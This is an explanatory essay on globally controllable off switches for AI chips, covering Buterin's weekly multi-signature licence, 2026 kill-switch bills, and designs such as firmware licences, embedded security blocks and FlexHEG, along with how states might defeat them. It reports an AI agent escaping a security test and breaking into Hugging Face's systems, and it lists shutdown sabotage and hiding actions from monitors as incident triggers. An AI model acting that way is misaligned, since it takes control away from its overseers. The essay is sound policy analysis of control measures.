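# Globally controllable off switches for AI hardware, and whether a compute treaty can slow everyone evenly

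## What is an off switch for AI hardware, and why make it global?

An off switch for AI hardware is an arrangement that lets some authority stop the specialised computer chips that artificial intelligence runs on. It can be a legal power to order a company to turn its machines off, control of the electricity supply, or a mechanism inside the chip. A global off switch would put most of the world's AI chips under one authority that many states have agreed on. Most supporters want to slow AI everywhere at once, in an emergency or to buy time for safety work, rather than end it. They expect that no country would slow down alone, because it would lose ground to its rivals. The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who suggested in January 2025 that industrial AI chips should stop working unless several international bodies keep signing a permission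 that covers all the chips at once.

### Chips, FLOP and the two uses of compute

An AI chip is a processor that mainly multiplies and adds, handling many numbers at once and very quickly. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Owners install thousands of these chips in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power lines, cooling equipment and fast cables between the machines. Compute is the total computing power the chips provide, based on their number, their speed and how long they run.

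Companies use compute to train models and to run them. In training, chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs are good. Running the model, also called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s at 40% of top speed (a reasonable figure for a big run) perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them roughly a month.

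An off switch that stops only training delays the next model but leaves today's models in service. If it stops only inference, today's models go out of service, but training of the next one continues on schedule.

### Why hardware

AI also needs data, ideas and skilled people, but a government would struggle to ration any of those. Ideas spread through papers and the people who know them, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy the file. Chips are easier to ration because they are physical objects that can't be copied the way a file can. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and running them takes a building and a good deal of electricity.

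AI chips also come from only a few firms. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a running estimate by the research group Epoch AI, five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Most designers hire another company to manufacture their chips, and for the best AI chips that company is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the chip busy. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Whoever controls one of these steps can limit the supply of new chips but can't switch off existing ones. China is trying to build its own version of every step, so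 production may not stay this concentrated.

Outsiders can already roughly count the world's AI chips without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the total from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, though this does not show which building a given chip is in. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the stock in May at around 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equals that of 2 million H100s, about a tenth of the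 world's stock in May.

If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips added in the past two years supply 84% of today's total, because older chips supply only 1/2.5², or 16%. So if makers built a mechanism only into new chips, it would cover most of the world's compute in about two years, without anyone having to retrofit old ones. But a treaty that limited the sale of new chips would slow this changeover.

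### Four kinds of switch

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions turn dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November guide for policymakers from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, starts from that precedent. It sorts the ways of stopping an AI system into levels, from the chips and buildings through the software to the networks over which the system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch there, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Action at each level can be narrow or broad, and broader action stops more unrelated work. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

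For slowing AI in general, most proposals come down to four kinds of switch:

- A government orders a company to stop a model. The company's engineers do it in software, quickly and as precisely as anyone likes. It works only on a company that obeys, and the chips themselves stay on, free for other work.
- Somebody cuts the power to a data centre. That might be the operator, the grid company or the police. The AI developer's consent is unnecessary, but everything else in the building stops too, and whoever controls the territory can turn the power back on.
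- The chip's maker disables it remotely, much as a phone maker can lock a stolen phone. The command has to get through. An owner who keeps the chips off the internet has a fair chance of never receiving it.
- The chip holds an expiring licence, a signed permission that needs regular renewal. If no renewal arrives, the chip stops.

With an order, a power cut or a remote command, chips keep running until somebody acts, so an owner who wants to keep going gains from every delay and every blocked message. An expiring licence removes this advantage because the chips stop when it runs out unless somebody renews it, and disconnecting them from the network blocks the renewal.

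Feldgoise and colleagues wrote about a different case, a single incident in progress. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad switches controlled by different parties. Before giving an order, officials would have to find out where the trouble comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch and how to reach them. A general slowdown avoids most of this investigation because it doesn't target a particular system, but it is also a broad measure, the kind Feldgoise and colleagues expect to cause the most collateral damage.

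### The national proposals of 2026

Legislators took up off switches in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By September, the head of the AI company Anthropic was calling for a slower pace, Wright (2026) reported in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*.

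The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of compute at American cloud prices, if the operator sells access to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. These operators would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes this as a power to order a slowdown or shutdown.

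Incidents that count include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct its makers did not intend. Fines run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime.

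The $100 million cost threshold corresponds to roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that an H100-hour costs $2.50, so the money buys 40 million hours, and that the chips run at 40% of top speed. As compute gets cheaper, the same money buys a bigger run, so the threshold in FLOP rises unless the Secretary, who must update the definitions every year, lowers it.

Two features limit how much the bill could slow AI. It targets a model and its users, so a company under an order would keep its chips, and none of the required capabilities would prevent it from using them to train a successor. The bill also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might well not have covered the event that prompted it.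 At the end of November, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

California is considering a kill switch for the most advanced AI models but has not created one. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law. One idea before them was a kill switch, with an independent body checking that it still works (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). Their recommendations, released on 18 November, include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,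 2026). The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

Members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The British government refused, and the Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government reasoned that blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to BBC reporting reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a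 similar point to the BBC, predicting that superintelligent systems from the United States would "steamroll" Britain regardless.

In October, British ministers proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), who opposes the amendment, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Smith also notes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. A British off switch would therefore have cut Britain off from AI while barely slowing AI's development.

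### Why one country's switch slows one country

The Cabinet Office's argument is somewhat weaker for the United States than for a country in Britain's position. An American order binds the company, so it would cover the company's models even in data centres abroad. The bill's definition of a covered operator has no nationality requirement, so a Chinese firm with a large enough model and enough revenue would meet it on paper. But the penalty is a fine, and a firm with no American assets or customers has little reason to pay. Foreign developers would keep training, and so would any government that builds models only for its own use. California's power would have the same gap, and its orders would carry less weight.

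The American plans are meant to stop one model that has gone wrong, and a national power may be enough for that. It is less suited to slowing AI for a year or two. If the United States shut down its own training clusters for a year, its rivals would have a year to catch up, and a president who can foresee that will be reluctant to order the shutdown. This is why there is interest in a switch that would stop every country.

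Stopping everyone doesn't settle what an even slowdown would be. People use the phrase in three senses, two of which are equal ceilings and equal percentage cuts. Suppose country A has 10 million H100-equivalents and country B has 2 million (invented figures). Under an equal ceiling of 1 million, A gives up 90% of its compute, B gives up half, and A loses its fivefold advantage. If both instead cut 90%, A keeps 1 million and B keeps 200,000, so A still has five times as much. B will presumably prefer equal ceilings and A equal percentage cuts, and both can say they are asking for equal treatment.

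An unchanged gap in capability means that A's best models lead B's by as much at the end of the slowdown as at the start. The gap has to be measured by what the models can do, because a slowdown changes how much progress a month's lead represents. This sense of evenness is probably the one that matters most to governments, and it is the hardest to put into a treaty. Inspectors can in principle count chips against a ceiling or a percentage, but capability also depends on data, training methods and how well each side uses its remaining chips. If only A uses a national switch, A is left with however many chips its own government allows while B keeps all 2 million, which is uneven in every one of these senses.

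## How would a switch that stops every chip at once work?

Buterin (2025) proposed his shared permission for all chips in *d/acc*, an essay about technologies that protect people without concentrating power. He was replying to critics from the AI safety community, who had argued that if superintelligence was perhaps six years away, there was no time to rely on building defences alone, and somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work down.

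### The soft pause

He preferred liability to hardware controls. He would make people pay for the damage AI does, starting with users and the companies that deploy and develop it. He even suggested charging the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks in the course of causing a catastrophe. He would support a "global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware", as Bitcoinist quotes him, only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

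Two complaints about ordinary regulation shaped the idea. The first is that rules tend to fit the technology of the day. A California bill of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a state-of-the-art model for $6 million. Buterin argues that limiting chips avoids this problem because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology. The second is that governments that pass safety laws usually exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. He would make the permission all-or-nothing to prevent such exemptions.

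The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Buterin thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He mentions simpler approaches, such as making owners register their hardware and prove where it is. In the more advanced version, manufacturers put a small trusted component into every industrial AI chip. The chip keeps running only if the component receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military affiliation.

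Buterin proposes cutting computing power by only 90 to 99% because the last few per cent is in laptops, home computers and small countries that never joined. Reaching it would mean putting kill switches in consumer devices and coercing those countries. He doesn't think this is necessary, since a ten- to hundredfold cut could decide whether people win a fast contest against a runaway AI. Having to go online to fetch the weekly signature is also a nuisance, but Buterin sees this as an advantage because it would make people resist any attempt to extend the scheme to consumer hardware.

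The percentage is the share of the world's compute that the switch covers. It isn't an adjustable setting, because a missing licence stops every chip that has the component and no others. If only new chips have the component and compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the switch would cover 90% of the total after about two and a half years and 99% after five. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. So by the time the switch covered 99% of compute, the laptops he wants to spare might match the supercomputers of its first year.

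### One week of the licence

Buterin describes the mechanism in a few sentences and doesn't specify how to build it. In a simple version, the three bodies agree on a short message every Monday, such as "AI chips may run until midnight next Monday". The message contains no serial number, owner or country. Each body then adds a digital signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

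The bodies publish the message with its signatures. Together they take up a few kilobytes, so a data centre can download them, receive them by radio broadcast or have someone bring them in on a memory stick. Buterin suggests that the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep in identical copies. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The component can't store or search a whole blockchain, so the proof is useful here mainly because it can be very short, and its secrecy hardly matters.

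The manufacturer writes the public keys of the three bodies into the trusted component. The component checks all three signatures and the date, then moves its deadline forward by a week.

A switch that stops every chip at once requires a clock that owners can't turn back. Engineers often avoid the need for a clock by having a device send a fresh random number for the authority to sign, which proves that the reply is new. But signing one chip's random number gives permission to that chip alone, and the scheme depends on there being no permissions for individual chips. Counting hours of use doesn't work well either. An owner could store spare chips for ten weeks, save the ten unused weekly licences, and run those chips for ten weeks after everybody else's had stopped.

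A chip stops by itself if no new licence arrives by the deadline. With weekly licences, if an emergency begins at a random time, the chips keep running for three and a half days on average and seven at most, even if the key holders decide immediately to stop them. An AI system that was copying itself across networks could do a lot in that time, so the licence is better suited to a deliberate slowdown than to an incident in progress. Daily licences would cut the average wait to twelve hours, but the bodies that sign them would have seven times as many chances to miss a signature.

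The signature method has to last as long as the chips do. Zvi (2026), in *AI #197*, reported on 3 December that the US government and eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A component with its checking procedure fixed in silicon can't get a new method in an update, as a web browser can. If the procedure does accept updates, whoever signs them can change the rules of the switch. A broken method would be worse here than in most systems, because one forged licence would work on every chip in the world.

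### Why one permission serves every chip

The switch applies to every chip at once because the message doesn't identify a particular device. In any given week, a chip runs only if it receives a string of data that passes a test, and every chip applies the same test, so a string that works on one chip works on all of them. To keep an army's chips running through a pause, the three bodies would have to give the army a new string every week and keep it from everyone else. A single leak would let the rest of the world's chips run until that string expired.

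Requiring proof of publication also prevents secret licensing. If the army's chips reject any licence that isn't on the public record, nobody can secretly give the army a licence, or a year's worth signed in advance. A legal order to shut down offers no such protection, because whoever drafts it can list exceptions. Buterin expects those exceptions to grow until they include the military.

This property prevents anyone from permitting only some chips to run, but a government can still stop selected chips by other means, such as by cutting off a company's electricity while keeping its own data centres on. The property also depends on three assumptions, and a determined state could attack any of them.

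The switch would stop every relevant chip only if they all had the component. Chips sold before the scheme began don't have it and would keep running. They would soon be a small share of the total, but after a stop they would be nearly all the chips still working, and the advantage would pass to whoever owned the most of them.

The switch works only if no chip accepts an extra key. A manufacturer could add a fourth public key to some of its chips on a government's orders, and the holder of the matching secret key could then license those chips on their own. Buterin suggests random inspection. If 1% of the chips in a large batch had the extra key, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.99^300). To recognise it, they would need to study the chip's design or open the chip, because they can't test for the key without its secret half.

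**The permission is hard to withhold from only some users**, because it is a few kilobytes of public data. A government that controls its country's internet could try to block the file and deliver it by hand to the users it favours. That would let it stop its own country's companies, but not anyone abroad.

The component needs a way to accept replacement keys. Over ten years, an international body may lose its key, have it stolen or cease to exist, and because all three signatures are required, any of these could permanently stop the world's AI chips. But whoever controls the replacement procedure in effect holds another key to every chip. Requiring proof of publication for replacements too would at least keep them from being made in secret.

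### How many signatures?

Buterin's proposal requires signatures from all three bodies to keep the chips running, so any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. This makes the chips easy to stop in a real emergency, but also easy to stop by mistake. Requiring fewer signatures would make both harder.

Suppose each of the three key holders wrongly withholds its signature in 0.1% of weeks, or about once in 19 years. Suppose also that each has a 30% chance of wrongly signing in a real emergency, and that they decide independently. Nobody has measured these rates, but they are enough to compare the rules.

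If all three bodies must sign, a year without a false stop requires 156 correct signatures. The chance of that is 0.999^156, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of a false stop each year. The switch misses an emergency only if all three bodies sign when they shouldn't, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%.

If two of three signatures are enough, a false stop happens only if two bodies fail in the same week. The chance of that is about three in a million each week, or 0.02% over a year. But any two bodies that misjudge an emergency can now keep the chips running, so the chance of missing an emergency rises to 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The change also weakens Buterin's condition about military affiliation. His rule lets the non-military body stop the chips by itself, but with two of three, two bodies with military ties could outvote it every week.

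Requiring signatures from four of five key holders keeps both risks low, with a 0.05% chance of a false stop in a year and a 3.1% chance of missing an emergency. On these assumptions, it is better at catching emergencies than requiring two of three signatures, and better at avoiding false stops than requiring three of three.

The weak point is the assumption that the bodies decide independently. International bodies are funded and pressured by many of the same governments, and they read the same intelligence. Suppose that they decide independently half the time, and that the other half they make one shared decision with the error rates of a single body.

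| Signatures needed | False stop in a year, independent | Missed emergency, independent | False stop in a year, bloc half the time | Missed emergency, bloc half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 16.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.02% | 21.6% | 2.6% | 25.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 16.5% |

A three-of-three rule becomes six times as likely to miss an emergency, and a two-of-three rule is no longer almost immune to accidents. Adding more key holders doesn't fix this, because a bloc that forms half the time, and errs 30% of the time when it does, misses 15% of emergencies by itself, however many members it has. If the bodies always acted together, every rule would give the same result as a single key holder: a 5.1% chance of a false stop each year and a 30% chance of missing an emergency.

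False stops also affect what people believe when the chips go off. If all three bodies had to sign to keep the chips running, and a real emergency came once in 50 years, about seven out of eight stops would be mistakes. Users would learn to assume a mistake, and within hours governments would be pressing the bodies to sign again. If two signatures were enough and the bodies acted independently, about one stop in a hundred would be a mistake, but that share would rise to nearly two-thirds if bodies acted as a bloc half the time.

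Some of the mistakes would be technical, and those are easier to prevent. If licences last two weeks but are renewed every week, a body has seven days to fix a broken signing machine, although a deliberate stop then takes a week longer. A body can also split its key among several offices. Ethereum already has tools that let several machines hold shares of one key and sign together, and *Native DVT for Ethereum staking* states that their guarantee holds if more than two-thirds of the machines are honest. Splitting the key protects against a fire or a corrupt employee, but not against an instruction from the body's own leadership.

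### Who would hold the keys?

Buterin doesn't name the three bodies. Signing one message a week takes little technical skill, but each body has to do it reliably for years and then, perhaps once, refuse while powerful governments and companies demand that it sign. Freese (2026), in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, argues that a pause button is political authority more than a technical feature, and that someone outside the race has to hold it. It is hard to find a state entirely outside the race. Even an international agency has its headquarters in some country and gets its budget from its members, and the largest contributors tend to include the countries with the most chips.

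Each body's rules for deciding whether to sign matter as much as the number of signatures. In the UN Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. If the Council had to pass a resolution each week before its key holder could sign, any permanent member could stop the world's AI chips with one vote. If the key holder signed automatically unless the Council passed a resolution against it, any permanent member could prevent a stop. The cryptography is the same in both cases, so a treaty would have to specify what happens by default. A body that decides by ordinary majority vote, or a director with a fixed term and a written mandate, might be a better choice than the Council.

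The arithmetic on blocs is a reason to choose key holders that answer to different governments. Three agencies that all depend on Washington, or all on Beijing, are almost a single key holder. Rivals are less likely to make the same mistake in an emergency, but they are more likely to disagree in ordinary weeks, and under a three-of-three rule any one of them could stop the chips. Each could also use that power to bargain, or even for blackmail.

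Buterin takes a similar position in his later *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which rejects the plan of letting well-meaning AI companies race ahead and use their lead to work on safety, because a small group would then be deciding for everyone. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a related proposal from the same month, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no one organisation holds them all. Like the weekly licence, the sandbox requires several parties to cooperate before the machine can run, but it applies to only one model and doesn't affect everybody else's chips.

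### What would justify a stop?

Buterin's condition for using the switch is warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage. A key holder would need a more exact condition. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning sign, but it is hard to imagine governments accepting a year without most AI chips because of it. OpenAI could deal with its own agent. Stopping everyone makes more sense when the problem has spread beyond any one company's control, or when several companies' newest models show the same dangerous behaviour and nobody knows how to prevent it.

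The companies hold most of the evidence about whether an incident is bad enough to justify a stop. The key holders would therefore need a right to see test results and incident reports, staff who understand them, and a written standard that states had agreed on in advance. Without a standard, governments would have to argue during the emergency about whether the incident was bad enough, when they already knew who stood to lose. The 30% error rate in the arithmetic is largely a guess about how that argument would go. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) describes experts still working out what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it.

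One alternative is to automate the shutdown. In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests installing mechanical circuit breakers, with no internet connection, that would trip by themselves and cut the power. This avoids the risk that a committee hesitates, but somebody still has to decide beforehand what trips the breakers. The design would also cut power to the internet in order to stop AI, which is much more drastic than a weekly licence.

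### Hospitals and other users

The switch would still stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones, because the component can't distinguish a training run from a weather forecast, or a chatbot from a program that reads X-rays. Exempting hospitals would require a licence that works only on hospital chips, and once such licences exist, the switch is no longer all-or-nothing. Armies could also use the exemption, since they run hospitals too.

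Some of the harm is avoidable without exemptions. Programs that read medical scans can often run on ordinary computers, which Buterin's scheme doesn't cover. Regulators could require hospitals to keep a local version of any AI tool they can't do without, just as they keep generators for power cuts. Hospitals would have a few days to switch over before a licence expired. Services that need a very large model have no such fallback, and neither do users who rent their computing from a cloud provider and have no machines of their own.

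The licence could also include a speed limit, which would still be the same for everyone. If it allowed every chip to run at 10% of full speed, total compute would fall by roughly 90% and nobody would go entirely without. Buterin doesn't propose this. Owners would decide how to use the remaining tenth, and an AI company might well use it for training instead of running the X-ray program. A government could require essential services to come first on its own territory, but then the rest of the world would have to trust it about what counted as essential.

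Buterin argues that having the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it. That is true if false stops are very rare. With a 14% chance of a false stop each year, every hospital, bank and cloud provider would have to plan to lose its AI chips suddenly about once every six or seven years, and would have to pay for backups all the time.

### Starting the chips again

The chips restart when the bodies publish a new licence. Under a three-of-three rule, all three must approve it, so any one body can start and prolong a pause alone. To keep the chips off for one to two years, that body would have to refuse between 52 and 104 weekly licences in a row, and others could pressure it every week to approve one. If the other two bodies disagree with it, two-thirds of the key holders will be on record saying that the chips should be running.

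The restart is also all-or-nothing. Stopping a chip erases nothing, so the model that caused the emergency is still on disk. Once the first new licence is issued, the model can run again wherever a copy survives. Before that happens, somebody would have to find the copies, or at least be able to contain them. Researchers would also want to study the model during the pause, but the scheme can't switch on a single laboratory for them. They would have to use consumer hardware or old chips without the component, which may be too little for a very large model. Safety work in general would face the same shortage, even though the pause is meant to give it time.

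A speed limit would make the restart less abrupt. The bodies could allow 10% of full speed for a month, then 25%, and lower the limit again if something went wrong. A treaty could also set a date when the pause ends unless a new decision extends it, so that one stubborn or captured key holder couldn't prolong it forever. The chips would have to enforce that date by running without a licence after, say, two years. An owner who could move a chip's clock forward could then end the pause early on that chip.

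### A moratorium now, or a switch for later

Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025. On the 16th, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium on building data centres, as Davidson reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025), citing AI's unregulated growth and its effects on jobs and on children's development. Buterin replied on X that it would be better to prepare a "pause button" that could cut compute by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute, Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025). He also wanted rules to distinguish the very largest clusters from consumer AI hardware, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

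A moratorium on construction takes effect immediately but leaves every existing chip running, and an American one leaves other countries free to build. A soft pause disrupts little at first but later removes most of the compute that people already use. The two measures also conflict. A moratorium would slow the spread of the component, but a country that keeps building in order to install it will have far more compute if the switch doesn't work.

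Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the call into a bill, which they announced on 25 March 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Buterin seems to have moved closer to their position since then. In November 2026 he was backing a slowdown of the data-centre race (Francis, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*).

Within days of the original essay, a user on X called it naive to expect a cut of 90 to 99% without military enforcement, which the user thought would clearly never happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult, and that this one is easier than other pauses because the hardware enforces it. States would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. A state that wanted to defect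 later would have to manufacture new chips, which takes months of preparation, whereas under a purely legal pause it could secretly flip a few switches.

The point about timing is good. A government may well accept a limit on everyone while it doesn't know who will be ahead when the limit applies, and a promise built into the chips is harder to take back than a signature on a treaty. Months of warning would also give other states a chance to react, but the reply leaves out what they would do. If a country with its own chip factories began to make chips without the component, the others would have to persuade it, punish it or give up the pause, which raises the objector's question about force again. A pause of one to two years is also long enough for a country to benefit from a few months' preparation, especially if it began preparing in secret before the stop. And the comparison with flipping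 switches holds only if a state can't disable the component in the chips it already has.

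## Can the switch be built so that a government cannot remove it?

A switch that a government cannot remove probably cannot be built with the technology available at the end of 2026. The owner of an AI chip keeps it in a building it controls, and may be a state with its own semiconductor laboratories. Such a state can work on the problem for years and ruin as many chips as it likes while learning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a hardware expert who said that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module, a device for guarding secret keys, that they had got hold of. AI chips may be even harder to protect, because the same chip has to do the work and enforce the rules on it, and a manufacturer that tightens security may have to delay or redesign the whole product.

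A switch can still be useful if removing it is slow. In an invented example, a state has a million chips and 100 specialist workstations, each of which needs a full day to free one chip. It can free 36,500 chips in a year. If a pause had left it with 10,000 working chips, 1% of its total, it would then have 46,500, more than four times as many but still under 5% of what it had before the pause. If its engineers instead find a flaw that software can exploit, they might free all million chips within days. Designers therefore worry more about a method that works on thousands of chips with little effort than about whether an expert can defeat one chip.

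### Licences that run out with use

In January 2024, two American policy institutes, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed "offline licensing". A chip would hold a signed licence for a set amount of computing and need a new one when that ran out, with no internet connection required. The scheme was meant mainly for export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop being useful once its licence ran out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes RAND's version as cutting a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

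The simplest version comes from James Petrie, who has designed several such mechanisms. His *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) puts the licence check into firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip, so a manufacturer could add it to existing chips with an update. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. The chip checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then counts down the cycles and stops at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

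The regulator keeps the secret key, and the firmware contains only the matching public key. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. Based on Nvidia's documentation, the H100 already seems to have the necessary features, which reject firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed and block a return to older versions. But Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where several customers may share a machine, and Ansari notes that they don't protect the chip from physical attack.

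The firmware version has a more basic weakness, which is that whoever can sign new firmware can replace the regulator's key or delete the check. The American government could remove the switch from Nvidia's chips with a legal order to Nvidia, without needing a laboratory, and China's government could do the same with Huawei. A firmware licence may restrain a foreign buyer, but it can't restrain the manufacturer's own government.

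### Thousands of locks on one chip

A later design would build the switch into the silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the chip's work. Each block would control a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or choosing where to send data.

When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit at the factory, then raises its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip's logic, and the chip no longer computes correctly. The main version of the block holds no secret,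 so an attacker cannot steal a key by taking the chip apart.

In most computer security, an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie's design is meant to require many successes, because the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion. Ansari considers 40,000 a tight limit once designers add the protections that smartcard makers have learned to include. That is a fair criticism, but even blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5% of the chip.

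The design suits export controls better than a global pause. Because each signature works for only one block, the authority could keep an army's chips running while it stopped everyone else's. Buterin's shared licence is meant to prevent this. The authority would also have to sign far more often. With the figures from one of Petrie's calculations (a thousand blocks per chip, a million chips and two renewals a day), it would sign two billion numbers a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can do that, but a key in constant use is easier to steal than one taken out of a safe once a week.

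Petrie's blocks have been proposed but not built. Chip designers would have to agree to include them, and a fault in the blocks could stop authorized chips from running.

### FlexHEG, a switch with changeable rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a more ambitious idea. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) assumes that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they are sure no credible effort would get around them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small computer, called the guarantee processor, that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the chip and the processor from tampering. Ideally the processor sits on the only path by which data enters or leaves the chip, so it can block the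 data as well as read it.

This allows rules that a plain off switch can't enforce, such as a limit on the computation that goes into one model. Each device keeps a log of how many operations every device has contributed, and sends the log along with its data. The log has to list each device separately, because a single running total can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and passes it back. The true total is 3,000, but a running total would add A's 2,000 again and reach 5,000.

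A FlexHEG device can also require a licence. The processor stops the chip if it runs too long without a new licence, and each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the device may use, so owners can't simply decline an update. If the processor has a reliable clock, as it ideally would, it could enforce Buterin's weekly message requirement, which Petrie's blocks could not do as designed.

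Unlike those blocks, the device contains secret keys, which it uses to sign reports and communicate with other devices. The enclosure therefore has to detect an intrusion and erase the keys before anyone can read them. It also has to destroy the chip so that the owner can't use it afterwards. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with a surge of voltage, memory cells that change permanently, or a thin layer of material that burns through critical parts. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone unplugged the machine.

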